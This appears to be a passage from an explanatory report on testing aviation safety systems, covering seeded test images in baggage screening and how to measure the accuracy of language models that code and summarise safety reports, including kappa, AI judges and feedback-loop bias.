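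Ordinary test images measure only the second of these if the system inserts them after the software has analyzed the scan. To test the whole process, the airport would have to insert them before the analysis and record whether the software flagged each one. The software might react to flaws in the inserted picture that a person wouldn't notice, so the airport would also need to run some tests with real objects in real bags.

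Several systems gained approval in 2025 and 2026:

- **Netherlands and Europe:** SeeTrue (2026), a software company, received Dutch certification in April 2025 and European approval in January 2026. It says airports that view images only on alarm have seen immediate gains in throughput, but its announcement gives no detection rates.
- **Germany:** Passenger Terminal Today's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* reported in January 2026 that Frankfurt was using detection software on more than 50 scanners. Staff decide what to do about the items it finds. The article doesn't say whether they also view the other images.
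- **Europe and Italy:** Smiths Detection, which makes scanners, gained European approval in April 2026 that includes alarm-only screening, according to Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*. Italy approved the software in July for use with two more types of tray, after checking that detection was equally good with them, as Passenger Terminal Today's *Smiths Detection wins ENAC certification for APIDS on Hi-Scan 6040 CTiX* reports.
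- **United States:** SeeTrue (2026) announced in July that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had certified its software for one type of scanner. Several airports have installed it in lanes for pre-vetted passengers.

The European approvals come from tests by the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC). The July list from ECAC (2026) includes only these two developers, both at Standard 1, although EU law provides for three standards. Each entry specifies the scanner, the trays and the exact version of the algorithm, so the approval is tied to a fixed product, much as EASA wants for certified AI. The list doesn't give detection or false alarm rates, so outsiders can't compare the systems.

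Suppliers also want their software to keep improving. Maastricht Aachen Airport began using an AI system for hold baggage on 1 July 2026. Passenger Terminal Today's *Maastricht Aachen Airport becomes first in the world* describes the system's algorithms as self-learning and says that an additional detection layer can continue to be trained. The article doesn't explain whether each retrained version needs new approval. If retrained versions don't need it, an airport would need new seeded tests after every update.

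### Where seeded tests mislead

Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic 600 test images looked, with at least 12 screeners rating each image. After correcting for the larger share of missed tests in their sample, they found that 34% of the images looked unrealistic, because the item was in an odd position or the scene was implausible. The figure was 65% for items placed among loose objects in a tray and 8% for items placed in bags.

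Screeners on a busy shift may notice fewer flaws than the raters, who had an hour's introduction to what to look for. But if screeners learn to spot the flaws instead of the threats, their scores will be too high. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overestimates how often screeners detect real threats. They still consider it useful for comparing screeners, because those who do better on test images also do better in certification tests.

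One remedy is to place more of the items in bags. Another is to prepare complete images of bags containing threats and check them in advance, but this works only where the screener can't see the real bag.

Screeners may also memorize the pictures in the library. At the airport in the study, each threat picture appeared about 376 times a year on average, spread across all the staff. Practice with familiar items may not help with new ones. In a University of Illinois study, 16 young adults got better at finding particular knives in X-ray images, but most of the improvement disappeared when the knives changed size. An airport could check for this by adding new pictures regularly and scoring their first appearances separately. If screeners caught 90% of the familiar items but only 70% of the new ones, the 70% rate would better indicate how well they would detect an unfamiliar threat.

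Becker and colleagues found a similar limit. In their second experiment, students searched for two different letters. When all the added trials contained one letter, the students got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking in the third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the added trials. Real weapons have more in common with one another than a T has with an O, so the benefit might extend to more items at an airport. If it doesn't, the tests will raise detection mainly for the kinds of item they contain, and the score will be a poor measure of how well screeners detect anything else.

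Inserting test images to address the rarity of real threats also makes threats more common in the images screeners see. A hit rate measured while 2–4% of images contain a threat may therefore not hold if the airport stops inserting test images. This matters less if the airport never stops, because screeners then always work at the higher prevalence.

Finally, a test image checks only one step of the security process. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, whereas screeners at the European airport missed 12% of test images. The two figures come from different kinds of test, so the gap does not measure how much inserted images overstate screeners' performance. It is still a good reason to also run covert tests, in which people carry real test objects through the checkpoint. GAO, the audit office of the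 US Congress, recommended that the TSA track whether it acts on the lessons of such tests, and the TSA agreed.

### Seeded tests in maintenance and air traffic control

Secret tests are fairly safe in baggage screening because the software reveals each one within seconds, before anyone acts on it. At worst, a passenger waits a little longer. A false entry placed in a maintenance record as a test could ground an airworthy aircraft, or lead a mechanic to replace the wrong part and introduce a new fault.

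A workshop could insert a picture of a known crack into a set of borescope images. When the inspector marked the crack or signed off the set, the software would have to tell them it was a test and keep the result out of the aircraft's records. It would then have to show them the original image, in case the inserted crack had covered a real one. If the software lost track of a test, it should block the sign-off until someone had resolved the problem.

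Testing with real parts is riskier because a cracked blade placed in a batch for inspection might end up in an engine if the inspector missed it. The workshop would need a second person to keep a list of the test parts and collect them all before releasing the batch. The workshop could also alter the blades so that they wouldn't fit an engine, provided inspectors couldn't see the difference.

In air traffic control, a false aircraft shown on a live radar display for even a few seconds could lead a controller to redirect a real aircraft or distract the controller from a real conflict. A badly timed test could also make crews break off their landings, as the false collision alerts near Washington did.

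The air traffic service could instead test controllers away from live traffic, using recorded traffic with added conflicts or radio exchanges with known readback errors. Controllers would probably be more alert than usual because they would know it was an exercise. Running short exercises every week, most of them free of errors, would reduce this problem, but the results would still be a best case. The service could compare these results with a sample of recordings from normal shifts, which reviewers would check for errors that controllers missed.

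Testing the software alone is much easier. Engineers can feed a copy of a maintenance tool or readback checker as many known errors as they like, as long as its outputs can't reach anyone who might act on them.

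## Language models that classify safety reports

Airlines and regulators receive far more safety reports than their analysts can study closely, so some now use language models to summarise the reports and suggest how to classify them. A wrong classification can hide a hazard from anyone who searches the database later, though it rarely endangers a flight the same day.

### From a report to a code

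EASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting in Support of Safety Intelligence* (2026) describes how reporting works in Europe. A pilot, controller or engineer tells their employer what happened, and the employer passes the report to the national authority or EASA. Reports are normally due within 72 hours of someone learning of the event. Analysts then code each report by choosing terms from a shared list for details such as the type of event and the phase of flight. Europe's central database received more than 350,000 reports in 2024.

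The best-known American system, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), is voluntary and confidential, and turned 50 in April 2026 (*50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies*, NASA, 2026). Two analysts screen each report, and those that need further analysis receive detailed codes. Analysts may contact the reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details and destroy the original report, according to *Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis* (2023).

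Suppose 24 crews report in one quarter that a new night roster leaves them exhausted, and their airline investigates any code that reaches 20 reports. If analysts code 15 of the reports as "fatigue" and nine as "confusion", neither code reaches 20 and nobody investigates. Different analysts tend to make different mistakes, but a model might make the same mistake every time a crew writes "long duty day" instead of "tired", which could leave all of those reports out of the fatigue count.

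### What is in use

The number of safety reports in EASA's member states doubled in eight years without a matching increase in staff. In 2025, EASA's head of safety data management set out a plan for three AI modules to help process the reports (Powel, in *AI and Data 4 Safety*). One would summarise a report and fill in mandatory fields. Another would compare a follow-up report with the existing record and propose changes. The third would propose a risk classification based on how many people an accident could have killed and which safety barriers remained. EASA aimed to finish the third module by mid-2025 and the others by the end of that year.

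Analysts would still have to review the results, and EASA planned to keep retraining the models on their feedback. It also planned to offer the tools to national authorities. EASA does not appear to have announced that any of the modules is in regular use.

Powel said that airlines were already using similar tools to meet their reporting duties. The UK CAA (2026), Britain's aviation regulator, announced a pilot project in spring to process mandatory reports with AI. It received about 60,000 of these reports in 2024. The FAA's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* describes "Ask ASIP", an assistant that lets analysts query safety data in ordinary language. In *Uncovering Resilient Behavior* (2025), NASA researchers proposed using the language model Llama 3.1 to search more than 250,000 ASRS narratives for examples of people coping well with problems.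 NASA does not appear to have announced that it uses AI to assign the official ASRS codes.

### What "85% accurate" can mean

Suppose two analysts independently read the same 200 reports and decide which are fatigue-related. Each marks 40 (20%), and they agree on 170 (85%).

| | B: fatigue | B: not fatigue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fatigue | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| A: not fatigue | 15 | 145 | 160 |
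| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

They would agree on many reports by chance. If each marked 20% at random, they would both mark 4% of reports (0.20 × 0.20) and both leave 64% unmarked (0.80 × 0.80), for a total of 68%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the analysts achieved:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

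Suppose a supplier calls its model "85% accurate" because it matched analyst A on 170 of the 200 reports, 40 of which A had marked as fatigue. A model that never marked anything as fatigue would match A on 160 reports, or 80%, with a kappa of 0. The 85% figure also doesn't show how many fatigue reports the model found. A model could reach 85% by marking only ten of A's 40 reports and no others, or by marking all 40 and another 30 that A did not mark. Both models would make 30 errors, but the first would miss three-quarters of the fatigue reports.

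The figure also does not show that the model was wrong on the other 15%. Analyst B disagreed with A on 30 reports too, and nobody has established which analyst was right. A model could match A on 98% of reports just by learning A's habits.

Kappa can mislead too, especially when a category is very common or very rare. Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*, had three reviewers annotate NTSB accident narratives. These are some of their results for how well the reviewers agreed on whether a narrative contained anything in a given category, measured with a version of kappa for more than two reviewers.

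| Category | Narratives on which all three agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Technical factor | 91.4% | 0.86 |
| Environmental factor | 59.5% | 0.46 |
| Event | 94.4% | 0.05 |
| Contributing factor | 94.8% | 0.06 |

Almost every accident narrative contains an event, so chance agreement on that category is very high and kappa is low even though the reviewers rarely differed. The low kappa for contributing factors is more worrying because the three reviewers never all agreed that one was present. They all found none in 220 of the 232 narratives and disagreed about the other 12. An airline should therefore ask for the full table of agreements and disagreements in each category, as well as kappa.

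### How models compare with human coders

An early test used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. *Examining the Potential of Generative Language Models for Aviation Safety Analysis* compared the human factors the model assigned to 9,984 ASRS reports with those in the analysts' official codes, using 12 categories. When the model assigned a factor, analysts had assigned the same one about 61% of the time. The model assigned most factors less often than the analysts did, and rarely chose "confusion" or "troubleshooting". It overused "training/qualification", perhaps because reporters mention training more explicitly.

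In 2026, Nanyonga and colleagues tested models on a harder task, which was to extract individual facts from 300 accident narratives, sort them into eight categories and identify which facts led to others. With its best prompt, the very small model SmolLM2 found 23% of the 3,763 facts in the reference answers, and 56% of the facts it extracted were correct. It was much worse at linking causes to effects. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, did better at both extraction and linking on a subset of 35 narratives. Both models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so these scores probably understate what an airline could achieve today.

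Recent studies outside aviation also found uneven results. In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), three commercial models coded 116 items from software developers' discussions ten times each. Without worked examples in the prompt, their average kappa with human coders was between 0.33 and 0.40, and they underused rare categories. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) compared several models' coding of fatal road crashes in Arkansas with official records. Agreement was relatively high for some details and consistently low for others.

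Weakness on rare categories matters in aviation because serious accidents often involve unusual circumstances. Powel worries that AI tools, while coding reports more consistently, will "smooth" the data so much that important details disappear. A model could score well on thousands of routine bird-strike reports and still miss the only report of a new kind of failure.

Some published accuracy figures don't count what a system missed. Nanyonga and colleagues describe an earlier system whose developers reported about 95% accuracy in extracting causes from accident reports. The developers checked the system's output against the source text, which measures precision but not how many causes the system failed to extract.

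### Why the correct answer is uncertain

Auditors have to rely on experts to judge whether "fatigue" was the right code for a report, because no later event will confirm it, and experts often disagree. Boesser and Jentsch (2021), in *Comparing Human and Machine Learning Classification of Human Factors in Incident Reports*, had six people each label 400 ASRS reports and found comparatively low agreement. Their machine-learning classifier had trouble with the same categories as the people did. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, agreement was low among both air traffic controllers and human-factors specialists when they coded incidents with a widely used list of human errors.

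Some categories overlap, so one analyst may code a tired pilot under "fatigue" while another chooses "physiological – other". Clearer definitions would help, but the facts may also be uncertain. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that ASRS does not verify or validate its reports, so a correctly coded report may still describe an event wrongly. ASRS also destroys the originals, so a later auditor can't consult everything the first analyst saw.

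Testing a model on the short synopses in ASRS records could overstate its accuracy as an aid for coding new reports, which have no synopsis yet. In *The record is part of the task*, Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) point out that the analyst who writes the synopsis also assigns the main problem. The analyst may use information that is missing from the public narrative. In their tests, neural networks that read text as a sequence identified aircraft-related problems better from the synopsis than from the reporter's much longer narrative, although simpler word-based models did not.

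The same team found a larger effect in GE Aerospace repair records, where parts transactions independently showed the correct answer. Scores for predicting which part the workshop would replace ranged from 0.33 to 0.91 out of 1, depending on which of three written records the model read. The later records included what technicians had learned during the repair. Auditors should therefore test a model only on text that will be available when someone needs the model's answer.

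### Tracing a summary to its source

A generated summary can contain invented details that may be hard to spot because they sound plausible. If a crew reports an unstable approach in rain, a model might add that the runway was slippery. To check a summary, a reviewer can split it into statements and look for the passage in the original report that supports each one. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) recommends keeping original reports alongside AI summaries and classifications, which makes this check possible.

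Asking the model to quote its evidence helps reviewers find the relevant passage faster but does not replace them. In tests by Nanyonga and colleagues, only 59% of the passages that SmolLM2 quoted with its best prompt appeared word for word in the narrative. Software can catch the other 41%, but a person still has to judge whether a real quotation supports the claim, because the words "engine failure" may come from a sentence that says the crew had ruled one out.

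A description can easily become separated from its source, even in published research. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) includes an ASRS narrative about a crew who received a warning about the wing slats on approach, declared an emergency and landed. The paper's explanation of the event describes a pilot who could not reduce power and asked to make a 360-degree turn, but neither detail is in the printed narrative. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Someone may have mixed up two records, but tracing each statement to its source would have exposed the mismatch.

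Tracing doesn't find omissions, because a missing fact leaves no statement to check. The reviewer has to find them by listing the important facts in the report and looking for each one in the summary. Tracing also doesn't catch mistakes in the report itself. GPT-3.5 once expanded "RON" as "routine overnight" instead of "remain overnight" because the reporter had made the same mistake.

AI can also introduce errors while helping a pilot write a report, and reviewers may later treat an invented detail as part of the source record. The pilot needs to be able to check and change the text before submitting it, and the system should keep the pilot's own words as well as the final version.

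There appears to be no public case in which text invented by AI in a safety report led to a wrong decision in aviation. This is weak reassurance, because an organisation that doesn't compare AI summaries with the original reports would be unlikely to discover such a case.

### Rerunning the same test after every change

Auditors can keep a fixed set of reports with agreed answers and rerun it whenever the model, the prompt or the list of codes changes. Results from Nanyonga and colleagues show why even a small prompt change needs testing. They used scores that combine precision and sensitivity to compare a prompt that always used the same four worked examples with one that chose four examples similar to each new report.

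| | Fixed examples | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| All categories | 31.5% | 32.3% |
| Environmental factors | 0.5% | 12.6% |
| Human factors | 16.0% | 5.4% |

The model became much better at finding environmental factors and much worse at finding human factors, but its overall score hardly changed. An airline that checked only the overall score would have missed both changes.

The test set should consist of unpublished reports where possible, because a commercial model may have been trained on public ones. It also needs new cases when the rules change. For example, *EU extends mandatory incident reporting* (cyviation) describes a 2026 regulation that adds drone operations and information security to Europe's mandatory reporting categories. An older test set would not measure how well a model codes those reports.

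Suppliers can create a similar problem by updating a model that customers use over the internet, sometimes without telling them. If 100 reports a month involve fatigue, and the old version detects 60 of them but the new one detects 90, the airline's chart would show a 50% rise in fatigue reports even though the actual number hadn't changed. An update that made the model miss more reports could hide a real rise.

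Besides requiring notice of changes, an airline can ask the supplier for a fixed model version. It should recode a few earlier months of reports with any new version so that the figures remain comparable. It can also send the same 50 test reports to the model every night. If two codes usually differ from one night to the next and one night 15 do, the supplier has probably changed something.

A language model may give different answers to the same question, so the airline has to measure that normal variation first. *Listening to the Workforce* (2026), a study of construction workers' attitudes to safety, ran 50 items through its model three times and required at least 90% of the codes to be identical across the runs. Such a test can expose an inconsistent model, but it can't detect a mistake that the model repeats in every run.

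### Double coding and AI judges

To estimate accuracy on current reports, two analysts can independently code a stratified sample without seeing the model's suggestions, and a third can settle their disagreements. Auditors can then use kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, to check whether the model disagrees with the analysts more than they disagree with each other. Auditors at the FAA would also have to save the model's outputs within seven days if the Department of Transportation's deletion rule applied to the tool.

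Double coding is expensive, so an organisation may want a second model to judge the first one's work, but the second model also makes errors. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), a study of models that judged the safety of chatbot replies, the judges agreed with human raters 62% to 71% of the time overall. Every judge agreed with the raters less than 60% of the time in one category, and the best judge reached 78% in another.

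Suppose 50 of 1,000 report summaries contain an invented detail. The judge flags 40 of these (80%), but also flags 95 of the 950 sound summaries (10%). It has flagged 135 summaries, which suggests an error rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 5%. Auditors who know how often the judge errs can correct the estimate:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

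= (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, or 5%

To measure the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate, human auditors have to check a sample of the summaries it flagged and a sample of those it passed. The measurements must be precise, because if the auditors put the false alarm rate at 12% instead of 10%, the formula would give an error rate of only 2.2%. They also need to repeat the measurements when either model changes. If both models come from the same supplier, one update could affect both.

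### When accepted suggestions become training labels

EASA's plan to retrain its models on user feedback could correct many errors if users notice them. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 reports a month, of which 200 involve fatigue. Its model flags 120 of these and no others. Analysts add the fatigue code to 20 of the 80 reports the model missed and accept the other 60 without it.

If engineers treat the accepted codes as correct, the new training data labels 140 of the 200 fatigue reports as fatigue and the other 60 as something else. Measured against those labels, the model found 120 of 140, a sensitivity of 86%, but its true sensitivity is 120 of 200, or 60%. A new version that learned the labels perfectly would find 140 of the 200, which is better than the old version, but its apparent sensitivity would be 100% and it would have learned to ignore the other 60. Training on accepted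 false alarms would also teach the model to repeat them.

The organisation can limit this by recording whether each code came from an analyst working alone, an accepted suggestion or a correction. It could also have analysts code a random 5% of reports without any suggestions. That would give it about 50 independently coded reports a month. About ten of those would involve fatigue, or about 120 a year. Engineers should reserve some of the independently coded reports for testing.

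The same problem can spread between organisations. Powel notes that an airline's AI may code a report before the regulator's AI processes it. If the second tool's input includes the first one's codes or summary, agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The regulator would need the original text of the reports, and its analysts would need to read some of those reports before looking at either tool's answer.
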